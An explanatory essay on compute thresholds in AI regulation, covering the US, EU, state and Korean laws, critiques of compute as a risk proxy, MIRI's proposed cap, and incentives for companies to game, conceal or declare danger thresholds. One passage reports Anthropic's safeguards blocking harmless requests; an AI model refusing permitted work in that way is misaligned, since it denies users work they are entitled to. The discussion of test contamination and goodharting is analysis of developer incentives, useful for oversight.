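Some of the companies that a compute threshold would cover were among the first to suggest one. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, lists several proposals from 2023. In May, Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, as a starting point for governing superintelligence. Microsoft wrote that month that a compute threshold might be the best available way to decide which models to regulate. In July, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and colleagues called for a national registry of large AI models.

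President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It required companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations to notify the federal government, describe how they protected the model's weights, and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order also required the Secretary of Commerce to define better technical conditions for reporting and keep them up to date. The two thresholds applied until the Secretary defined those conditions.

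The order did not explain why it used 10^26 or who had proposed it. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, an Associated Press story from September 2024, reported that the people behind such rules saw them as an imperfect way to separate the best existing models from the next generation. Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023, took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). The threshold fits the reported purpose because it was twice that figure, and with training compute growing about fourfold a year, developers could expect to reach it in about six months.

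The Associated Press story also described 10^26 as a number of operations "per second", which confuses a total with a speed. Pistillo and colleagues compare training compute to the distance a car has traveled. A computer that performed 10^26 operations per second would need about 320 billion A100 chips, so a reader who took the story literally would have thought the order applied to nobody.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. A week earlier, the outgoing administration had used 10^26 again in its AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export controls on chips and powerful models. The new administration abandoned the framework in May.

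### How the EU arrived at 10^25

The EU set its compute threshold during a few weeks of bargaining in late 2023. The European Parliament negotiated with the Council, which represents national governments and was chaired by Spain, and the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces this one. Companies lobbied the negotiators. In October, Google (2023) argued that any extra tier of rules should depend on models' evaluation results, not on compute, and wanted voluntary codes or similar forums to settle the details.

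In November, Parliament's lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, drafted four criteria with firm thresholds for identifying "high-impact" models, according to IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria*. France and Germany wanted a single category of model and self-regulation by the companies. The Commission responded with two levels of rules, one for ordinary general-purpose models and a stricter one for models with systemic risk, according to the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*.

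On November 28, the Spanish presidency circulated a draft that used the American compute threshold. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) presumed that a model had "high-impact capabilities" if its compute exceeded 10^26 FLOP. It separately presumed that a model had a significant impact on the EU market if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

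The next version, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 and dropped the separate test for business users. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a report on December 7 that the negotiators had provisionally accepted the new threshold. They reached a political agreement on the whole law the next day. The compromise text marks its changes against an earlier Commission proposal, so Commission staff probably drafted it, but it doesn't identify who chose 10^25.

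Lawmakers may have lowered the threshold to fit the law's definition of high-impact capabilities, which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. At 10^26, the presumption would probably not have applied to any existing model, even the most advanced. The legal scholar Hacker (2023) estimated that at 10^25 it applied to GPT-4, possibly Gemini, and perhaps one or two others.

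Hacker still thought 10^25 was too high. RCG, a research group on global catastrophic risks, had suggested starting at 10^24, which only seven models exceeded at the time. All three numbers are powers of ten, and nobody had shown that danger began at any of them. Negotiators were choosing whether to cover roughly zero, four or seven models, and they could see how each choice would affect particular companies.

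The choice also determined how much money a developer could spend before the stricter rules applied. The Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, estimated these amounts for training on Nvidia's H100 chips. He assumed that the chips ran at 40 percent of their maximum speed and cost $2 an hour each, then added 50 percent for bugs and failed runs. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would cost about $10 million, and 10^26 about $104 million. Very few companies had spent $100 million on one training run, but many had spent $10 million, so Clark predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more models than it expected.

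### Thresholds in California, New York and South Korea

American states adopted the 10^26 threshold and added minimum costs. In February 2024, the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which at first used only the compute threshold. The final version also required that the computing power cost more than $100 million. The bill applied to a company that fine-tuned another developer's covered model if the company used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Wiener defended the 10^26 threshold by saying that it exempted existing models, which developers had already tested for highly hazardous abilities.

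Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53 requires much less of companies than SB 1047 would have, so the threshold was probably not his only reason for the veto.

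| Law | Compute | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 | more than 10^26 | computing power cost more than $100 million | vetoed in 2024 |
| California, SB 53 | more than 10^26 | strictest duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million a year | in force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | more than 10^26 | computing power cost more than $100 million | amended before taking effect |
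| New York, RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | more than 10^26 | revenue above $500 million a year | takes effect in January 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | at least 10^26 | none for the safety duties | in force since January 2026 |

The states' move from training cost to revenue matters because the two tests have different weaknesses. Clark estimated that 10^26 FLOP would cost almost exactly $100 million, the limit in SB 1047. If computing power became half as expensive, a developer could use nearly twice as much before reaching that limit, which would in effect raise the compute threshold. Under a revenue test, a well-funded start-up with few customers could train a model as powerful as Google's and still escape the strictest duties.

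The original RAISE Act also covered models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers, if the computing power for the distillation cost more than $5 million. This addressed a gap, because a distilled model can gain much of the larger model's ability with little training of its own.

South Korea's law let the government choose the compute threshold, which it set by decree. Compute alone isn't sufficient, because the decree's criteria also include whether a system uses the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. South Korea uses revenue and user numbers separately, to decide which foreign companies must appoint a local representative. The requirement applies to those with annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won, AI service revenue of at least 10 billion won, or a million daily users in the country.

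These governments also differ in how easily they can change their compute thresholds. South Korea's government can amend its decree without a vote in parliament. California's Department of Technology will recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

### Who can revise the EU's threshold

The EU's negotiators argued about both the threshold and who should control later changes to it. Spain's draft let the Commission update the threshold through implementing acts, a procedure that gives national governments more influence. The December compromise switched to delegated acts, which Parliament had wanted. Under this procedure, the Commission writes the change, and either Parliament or the Council can block it.

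The final law requires the Commission to use this power when necessary to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. The Commission can therefore raise or lower the 10^25 threshold and add other benchmarks without reopening the whole law. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the aim as continuing "to single out the most advanced models".

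Passing the threshold also creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risks. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25, or of learning that it will. The developer may then argue that its model is an exception and does not pose such risks. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that this argument must rest on what the model can do. If the Commission finds the evidence too weak, the stricter rules apply.

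The Commission can also designate a model that falls below 10^25, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers criteria listed in an annex, including the model's performance, access to tools and number of users. Spain's figure of 10,000 business users remains in the annex as a sign of wide reach. The Commission could use this power on a model like DeepSeek-V3, but it would have to notice the model and justify the designation, whereas the developer of a model above 10^25 has to notify the Commission.

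By 2026 the threshold was out of date. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it and that the Commission had not committed to doing so. EU legislators amended the AI Act that year, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, describes the amendments as a response to problems such as missing technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight.

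On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for AI models. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Even if the rules are sensible, a threshold that catches too many models leaves these staff less time for the most advanced systems, because they also have to look at models that are several years behind.

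### From 10^22 to 10^23 for general-purpose models

The Commission revised a lower threshold much faster. The AI Act places lighter duties, such as documentation and a copyright policy, on every "general-purpose" model, but it doesn't say how much computation makes a model general-purpose. In April 2025 the Commission suggested 10^22 FLOP in a working paper and asked for comments. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that the final guidelines, published on July 18, raised this to 10^23. The model must also be able to generate language, or images or video from text.

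PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because that is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. The Commission compared eight reference models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, which had taken between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

The billion-parameter figure dates from the 2023 negotiations, when the December compromise proposed treating models of at least that size as capable of "significant generality". Training compute also depends on the amount of training data. By the formula above, a billion-parameter model reaches 10^22 FLOP after about 1.7 trillion tokens and 10^23 after about 17 trillion. By raising the threshold tenfold, the Commission in effect assumed ten times as much training data for a model of the same size.

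This explanation is better than any given for 10^25, because outsiders can check the reference models and dispute the assumption. The Commission could make the change in three months because the number appears only in guidelines, as an "indicative criterion". It can easily correct such guidance, but it can also loosen it without asking Parliament or the Council.

The guidelines also cover companies that modify other developers' models. Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI* describes a draft rule under which such a company takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission kept this rule. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, a third is about as much compute as DeepSeek used to train V3 from scratch.

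### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for what a model can do, and an even cruder one for the risk it poses. They defend it as an initial filter that takes little effort to apply and picks out the models regulators should examine more closely. In their view, exceeding a compute threshold should lead to notification and testing, and the test results should determine which safeguards a model needs.

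They give several reasons. Studies of scaling laws have found that models trained with more compute make more accurate predictions, and better predictions tend to come with broader abilities. Developers can calculate compute before training, while a capability evaluation needs a finished model. Companies that rent out chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without learning the model's details. Compute costs money, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. A developer who uses less compute to avoid the rules will usually end up with a weaker model.

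In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere, wrote that such thresholds are "likely to fail to mitigate risk". She found no justification for 10^25 or 10^26 in any of the policies that used them. Some known harms, such as toxic output and leaks of private training data, grow with scale, but they appear in models far below either threshold. She also argued that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody can tell whether a threshold is in the right place.

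Hooker's evidence includes small models that beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. But this comparison is by size, and the two models differ less in training compute because Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. The formula gives roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon, so Falcon has about 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute. BLOOM, another large model Hooker cites, took about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than the small Llama.

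Hooker's conclusion still holds even with this correction, because Falcon used five times as much compute and did worse. DeepSeek-V3, which appeared five months after her paper, is even better evidence, because it beat a model that had used more than 11 times as much compute.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the thresholds' purpose, which is to filter models for more accurate tests, so the thresholds don't have to measure risk accurately themselves. This answers the complaint that they catch harmless models, because a developer can test such a model and show that it is harmless. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that they miss dangerous models, because models below the threshold are never sent on to those tests. The EU can partly address this by using its power to designate models, but SB 53 gives California's regulators no similar power.

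Hooker suggests replacing the fixed number with one that adjusts each year, for example to a percentile of the models released, and combining compute with other measures in a risk index. Heim and Koessler also favor eventually adding other measures, such as capability evaluations or numbers of users, but object to using them at the first stage because nobody can test a model or count its users before it exists. The think tank CERRE (2025) has since argued that the AI Act's reliance on compute departs from the EU's principle of technological neutrality, and that compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk.

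Other critics object to the principle. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if 10^26 FLOP were needed to cure cancer. None of these laws prohibits training above the threshold, though his question would be a strong objection to one that did. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, conceded that the thresholds don't capture exactly what regulators want, but he called it "a poor argument" to conclude that there should be no rules at all.

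### What progress does to a fixed number

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. The required compute falls about threefold a year, according to the estimate that Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* uses, and newer data suggest a faster fall. Meanwhile, the largest training runs have been growing about fourfold a year. Suppose a legislature sets a threshold of 10^25 when the largest run is 5 × 10^25, and both trends continue:

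| Years later | Compute for the ability that once took 10^25 | Largest training run | One-tenth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 3.2 × 10^27 | 3.2 × 10^26 |

A legislature should keep lowering its threshold if it wants to catch a particular dangerous ability, following the second column, and keep raising it if it wants to catch the most advanced models, perhaps following the last column. After three years the two thresholds differ by a factor of almost 900, and leaving the threshold at 10^25 serves neither purpose. Progress is less smooth in practice. Kumar and Manning estimate that the largest model released in 2024 used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly less than the largest of 2023.

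The EU says it wants to single out the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. But raising it would exempt some models from the stricter rules even though they are no less dangerous than before. Heim and Koessler think this can be justified if experience shows that such models pose little risk, or if society has become better at coping with them. The fact that developers have since trained larger models does not by itself justify raising the threshold.

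Developers now use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning, which makes it harder to decide what compute to count toward a threshold. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the first large training run. Later training usually added about 1 percent more compute, although it could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute would. That advice is now outdated. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 from V3, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute puts R1's total at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which implies that the later training added roughly a fifth to V3's compute. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 80 percent on a well-known mathematics contest, up from 39 percent for V3.

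The AI Act's recitals count compute used to improve a model before release, including compute for fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. SB 53 also counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both laws therefore handle this change better than a rule that counted only the first training run would.

None of these thresholds counts the computation a model uses while answering a question. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored higher on the ARC-AGI puzzles when it used more computation on each one, although its training compute stayed the same. A regulator who looks only at training compute would have a single figure for the model, although its abilities depend partly on how much its user is willing to spend. Hooker pointed out this gap before OpenAI announced o3.

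### How many models the thresholds will catch

Kumar and Manning forecast how many released models will have passed each threshold by the end of 2028. They first projected the total computation that developers will use for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is an average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with the lower one weighted three times as heavily. They assumed that 40 percent of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training computation among large and small models in the proportions they had observed between 2017 and 2023.

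| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The number of models above the EU's threshold had thus grown from perhaps four to about 30 in less than 18 months, as Clark predicted. In the latest report, from April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the coming months. If the number grew steadily from 30 to the median forecast, it would rise by fewer than 20 in the first year, so the actual number may exceed the forecast.

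The number of models the EU will have to regulate could be lower or higher than these counts. Some developers will never offer their models in Europe, and some models make only images or video and may not count as general-purpose. But the forecast leaves out companies that modify existing models heavily enough to take on duties of their own. If all 165 models did fall under the EU's rules and its evaluation unit did not grow, each of the unit's 36 members would be responsible for four or five.

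A threshold that moved with the largest training run would keep regulators' workload steadier. Kumar and Manning estimate that about 14 to 16 new models a year will fall within a factor of ten of the largest run. But a model that needed close examination one year could escape it the next with the same abilities, because a competitor had trained something bigger. Developers would also find it harder to predict whether their models would be covered, and predictability is one of the main attractions of a fixed threshold.

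### A proposed cap of 10^24

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence until somebody can do it safely, has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would require approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models, including those above the cap, but could add at most 10^23 FLOP of training to them.

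MIRI would prefer to limit abilities directly. But nobody can measure a model's abilities until after training, and by then it may be too late to contain a dangerous one. An inspector can limit compute before training starts.

MIRI chose a cap of 10^24 FLOP without claiming to know where the danger begins. Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence. Scaling laws can't be used to work it out, because they predict how accurately a model guesses text and assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. It therefore set the cap well below the computation used to train the most advanced models, even though it did not consider those models dangerous in the relevant sense. A training run at the cap would cost around a million dollars,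 and DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times as much computation as the cap would allow.

Part of the remaining gap allows for delay, since MIRI expected an agreement to take one or two years to come into force. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve what took 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the time of the proposal. Once in force, the agreement would restrict research into better algorithms, because further efficiency gains would make the cap less strict every year.

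The lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP is high enough that hobbyists should not pass it by accident. The cap of 10^24 FLOP is harder to enforce. MIRI would monitor any cluster of more than about 16 H100 chips, and it calculates that 16 chips running constantly at full speed would need 730 days to reach the cap. At 40 percent of full speed, as Clark assumed, a secret run on 16 chips would take five years, but a group with several hidden clusters could finish much sooner.

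Uncertainty about how much compute is dangerous supports a low cap only if one accepts that a dangerous level exists and that crossing it would be far worse than getting AI's benefits late. Someone who doubts either claim will see a cap of 10^24 FLOP as a ban on useful models that have done no great harm. MIRI acknowledges that a cap set too low would sacrifice a huge amount of value, and its proposed agreement lets the parties change all the thresholds later.

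## What thresholds encourage companies to do

Developers can plan around a fixed threshold because they know it in advance. If crossing it would bring extra obligations, they have a reason to avoid doing so. How hard they try depends on how much the obligations would cost and how precisely they can control the measured value.

### Notches

Economists call this kind of line a notch. Obligations or taxes jump there, so being just below it is worth much more than being just above it. Suppose each additional 10^24 FLOP of training earns a developer $1 million, and rules costing $3 million apply above 10^25 FLOP. Training with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would earn $2 million more than stopping at the line but add $3 million in compliance costs. The developer should therefore stop at the line unless it wants to go beyond 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

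If many developers reason this way, there will be unusually many models just below the line and unusually few just above it. *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities* looks for the same two signs in tax data from Pakistan. It adds that there is often a range just above a notch that nobody should choose, like the range from 1.0 to 1.3 × 10^25 in the example. Anyone still in that range probably found it hard to adjust.

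The best-known case is French employment law. Once a French firm had 50 employees, it had to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of its payroll, create a health and safety committee, and report in detail on its labor contracts every month, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, examined tax records covering all French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of manufacturing firms dropped sharply between 49 and 50 employees. About 12 percent of firms with 49 employees stayed at exactly that size for two years running, compared with 4 percent of those with 47 and 2 percent of those with 52. Firms just below the line were also unusually productive for their size, which suggests some would otherwise have grown.

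The researchers estimate that the duties cost firms about as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labor. Costs jumped only slightly at the line itself, by roughly a fifth of one average salary a year, but firms still avoided crossing it. In their model, a firm crosses the line only if it is productive enough to employ about 59 people.

The bulge at 49 comes from a direct count, so it is solid evidence that firms respond to thresholds. The estimate of harm to the French economy is much less certain because it comes from the model. Garicano and colleagues put the harm at 3.4 percent of GDP if wages can't fall freely and 1.3 percent if they can. They also note that researchers studying Italy, Portugal, Sri Lanka and India found slower growth just below employment thresholds but little clustering. Overlapping rules, patchy enforcement or inaccurate employment figures could explain this, so little clustering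 doesn't prove that firms ignore a threshold.

### Whether AI models cluster below compute thresholds

Nobody seems to have published a test for such clustering among AI models. The closest thing to usable data is a list by the research group Epoch AI, which runs to about mid-2025 and contains 33 models that probably used at least 10^25 FLOP. Six of them have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, where there should be a gap if companies were keeping models below the EU's threshold.

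That is only weak evidence against avoidance. The list leaves out models below the line, so readers can't use it to check whether models cluster there, and Epoch AI could not confidently say which side another 22 models fall on. When developers don't disclose enough about training, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores, and those estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For one of the six models, Inflection-2.5, the developer's comparison with GPT-4 implies about 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI still put it at 10^25 because it outperformed an earlier model that had used that much.

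Even detailed records would leave some doubt about how much compute a model used. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre compared two standard ways of calculating training compute, one from a model's size and data and the other from the hardware, and the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP by one method could therefore be at 1.26 × 10^25 by the other, which is over the 10^25 threshold, whereas a French firm can simply count whether it has 49 or 50 employees. This uncertainty would blur any clustering and lets a developer near the threshold choose the more convenient method. The Joint Research Centre suggests averaging the two.

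The EU's notification rule also makes it harder to check whether models cluster just below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, because developers only have to report models above it. The Commission would have to ask for figures from companies that had no duty to notify it.

Clustering may be less common in AI than among French firms. The French firms that held back would otherwise have been up to about 20 percent above the threshold. The largest training runs have been growing about fourfold a year, and at that pace a leading developer would pass through that range in about seven weeks. It would also lose far more by falling behind its rivals than it would save on paperwork. Staying below the threshold makes more sense for a smaller developer with no plans to compete at the frontier. Kumar and Manning suggest that compute rules might make covered models less attractive to release, but they did not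 measure this.

A developer may also use less compute for reasons unrelated to the law. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* attributes the drop to OpenAI's focus on post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training run. Anyone who saw only the compute figures could mistake the drop for an attempt to avoid a legal threshold.

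### Chips designed to fit under a limit

AI chips provide much clearer evidence. The United States restricts exports to China of chips above certain performance limits, including a "total processing power" of 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card exceeded this by about 10 percent. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon'*, Nvidia therefore made a version for China, the RTX 4090D, that scored 4,707, about 2 percent below the limit. Its successor, the RTX 5090D, scored 4,750, about 1 percent below the limit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance*.

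Nvidia had done something similar with its data-center chips. TechPowerUp describes the A800 and H800 as reduced-performance versions of the A100 and H100, designed to stay below the American limits. The government later restricted them too, and PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* lists them alongside the originals as controlled chips.

These chips show that an AI company will design a product to fit a threshold, at least when it can control the number precisely and a huge market depends on it. With a compute threshold for models, companies have less precise control over the number, and less of their market depends on staying below it. Crossing that threshold brings duties, whereas a company needs a license to sell a chip above the export limit in China.

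*Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), a theoretical paper, predicts similar behavior when a law sets a minimum degree of openness for AI models. In the paper's analysis, a developer either opens its model exactly as far as the law requires or keeps it closed and accepts the penalty. If the penalty and the required openness are both too high, the developer doesn't release the model at all. Nobody has tested this prediction on real companies, but it suggests that a threshold may lead companies to do only the minimum.

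### The incentive not to declare

A safety framework places burdens on a company once it declares that its model has reached a danger threshold, so the company can avoid them by not making the declaration. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, wrote that declaring a model to have crossed either of two higher thresholds, one for biological and similar weapons and one for AI research, could have been "extremely damaging to the company". The old policy would then have required a pause or slowdown, which he thought would bring the public little benefit if other developers carried on. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to say that the company's safeguards were on track.

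Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions as a result. Williams and Freund also describe the incentive, mainly as one of Anthropic's arguments for changing the policy, and warn that it could give a misleading picture of the risk. They add that Anthropic had never clearly defined the safeguards for the next level. Staff were therefore deciding whether to trigger requirements when nobody could say how burdensome they would be, although most people expected them to include protection against theft by governments.

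Suppose a model has reached a danger threshold and the company would lose 200 units by declaring it. If the company stays silent and is caught, it loses 500 through fines, lost customers and damage to its reputation. Its expected loss from staying silent is 500 multiplied by the chance of being caught.

| Chance of being caught | Expected cost of silence | Cost of declaring | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
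| 50% | 250 | 200 | Declare |
| 40% | 200 | 200 | No difference |
| 20% | 100 | 200 | Stay silent |

Vague wording lowers the chance that a company will be caught if it stays silent about a threshold its model has reached. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that outsiders will eventually see the test results. If the threshold is a number, anyone who sees the results can tell that the model reached it, so the chance of being caught is 50 percent. If the threshold is "significant" help to a novice, perhaps only 40 percent of the people who could hold the company to account would agree that the model reached it. The chance of being caught falls to 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent, so the company risks less by staying silent. It can do so without anyone lying, because staff who are honestly unsure whether the model reached the threshold can settle on the answer that saves money.

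At a 20 percent chance of being caught, the company will declare the threshold met only if the penalty rises above 1,000 or the cost of declaring falls below 100. Legislators can raise the penalty, and outside evaluators with access to the results can raise the chance of being caught. Anthropic instead made declaring less burdensome by dropping its commitment to pause. Karnofsky argues that a company can be honest about risk more easily when it hasn't imposed excessive consequences on itself for reaching certain conclusions. Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met less than nine months after dropping the commitment, which fits his argument. But a threshold that triggers no burdensome consequences gives the public less protection once a company declares it met.

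Companies can also rewrite the threshold. If criticism of the rewrite causes a loss of 120, the company loses less by rewriting than by declaring. It also loses less on average than by staying silent whenever the chance of being caught is above 24 percent. With these numbers, the company never declares. Critics raised the same problem in their replies to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One objected that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically.

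The numbers in the example are invented, and nobody has measured how often this incentive changes a finding. Karnofsky's account is valuable because he admits to a pressure that reflects badly on his own company, but he was defending a policy that removed the pressure, so he had a reason to emphasize it. A better test would be to give independent experts the same evidence and see whether they reach the same finding as the company. The closest thing to such a comparison is METR's review in November 2026, in which METR thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the AI research threshold.

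### The incentive to declare early

A company can also benefit from declaring that its model has reached a threshold. The declaration signals to customers and investors that the model is powerful, and it may lead governments to act. If these benefits were worth 250 in the example above, the company would gain 50 by declaring, even if its model had not reached the threshold. Vague wording would help the company here too, because outsiders would find it hard to prove that the declaration was premature.

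We would therefore expect companies to be quick to declare milestones that carry no obligations and slow to declare those that do. Older claims of human-level performance fit the first part of that prediction. Microsoft made strong claims about ImageNet and speech recognition based on thin margins, though this doesn't show that it did so for publicity or funding.

The evidence on danger thresholds is mixed. Anthropic has openly said it wants its declarations to influence policy, which gives it a reason to declare early, since a warning is more useful before the danger is severe. Its precautionary safeguards for Claude Opus 4 could be seen as an example, because more than nine months later Karnofsky still saw no compelling evidence that the risk was high. But Anthropic never said that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and the safeguards cost it money and annoyed some customers by blocking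 harmless requests.

Karnofsky also gives a reason declaring early may not work. He expected that if one company paused without strong evidence of danger, people would see it mostly as "crying wolf" and some competitors would treat it as an opportunity. A company that raises a false alarm may also find it harder to get attention for a real one. If he is right, declaring early is a poor way to influence policy, though it could still be good advertising.

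Anthropic's declaration about AI research is particularly hard to interpret because it appeared in a prospectus. Investors might see rapid AI progress as a reason to buy shares, but companies also use a prospectus to disclose risks, and they can be sued for leaving one out. The declaration could therefore be meant to attract investors or to protect the company from lawsuits.

### Training for the test

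A company can also try to raise or lower the score itself. Karnofsky worries about "goodharting", named after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people target it. He thinks people carrying out a safety requirement they find unreasonable may try hard to meet its exact wording while ignoring its purpose.

Contamination is the simplest way to get a misleading score on a capability test. If a model has memorized a share c of the test and can answer a share s of new questions, its score will be about c + (1 − c)s. A model that can solve 80 percent of new problems would reach a threshold of 85 percent if it had memorized a quarter of the test. Contamination can happen by accident because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, so a contaminated score does not prove that a company cheated.

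A high score on a test for a danger threshold is bad news for a company. If it wanted to avoid declaring the threshold met, it could dismiss the score as the result of contamination. OpenAI suspected contamination in Astra's perfect score, but it tested the model on newer flaws and then declared the threshold met.

Selective reporting is easier to document than the reasons for it. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra highlighted the higher of its two ARC-AGI-3 scores, but both were public, so readers could judge for themselves. More often, the details needed to judge a score are missing, as the 2025 comparison of three reports on biological and chemical tests and the 2026 audit of image benchmarks both found. Neither study could show whether companies had left the details out to make their models look better or safer.

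Developers can also optimize for a compute threshold by improving a model in ways that add little to the official total. The Joint Research Centre gives the example of Tülu 405B, which researchers trained to prefer answers that another AI system had rated highly. This stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original model, but raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. The Centre thinks developers should not normally have to track such small amounts in detail, but warns that low-compute techniques like this one can greatly improve the specific abilities that regulators worry about.

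It also recommends leaving out experiments that a developer abandons, and not adding up the compute of separate models that work together. Under the second rule, a developer could in principle train several models just below 10^25 FLOP and send each question to whichever was best at it. The Joint Research Centre considers this a limited danger, because combining models usually doesn't create abilities that none of them has. Even if that's true, a set of specialist models could still be more useful to an attacker than any one of them.

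### Thresholds as a spur to build safeguards

Thresholds can also get companies to do useful work. Anthropic credits its ASL-3 standard with pushing it to develop more accurate classifiers for dangerous requests and answers. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's refusals) without something very much like this policy. His claim covers only the uses the standard singled out, mainly help with chemical and biological weapons.

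His explanation is mostly about how large organizations work. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them running cheaply. Other staff had to deal with customers who complained about false alarms or asked for exemptions. Partners that sold access to the models had to apply the same rules. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. A published requirement, with an executive responsible for it, gave them a common goal. The company also had to publish a report on its safeguards, so anyone who wanted to weaken one knew that Anthropic would have to explain the change in the next update.

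Karnofsky is less sure that all of this was the best use of people's time. The same standard led Anthropic to focus on a few measures against model-weight theft, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems. He thinks those limits were a reasonable bet but worries that the company neglected many smaller improvements that would have made it safer overall. Staff also disagreed about whether the standard required protection against skilled employees.

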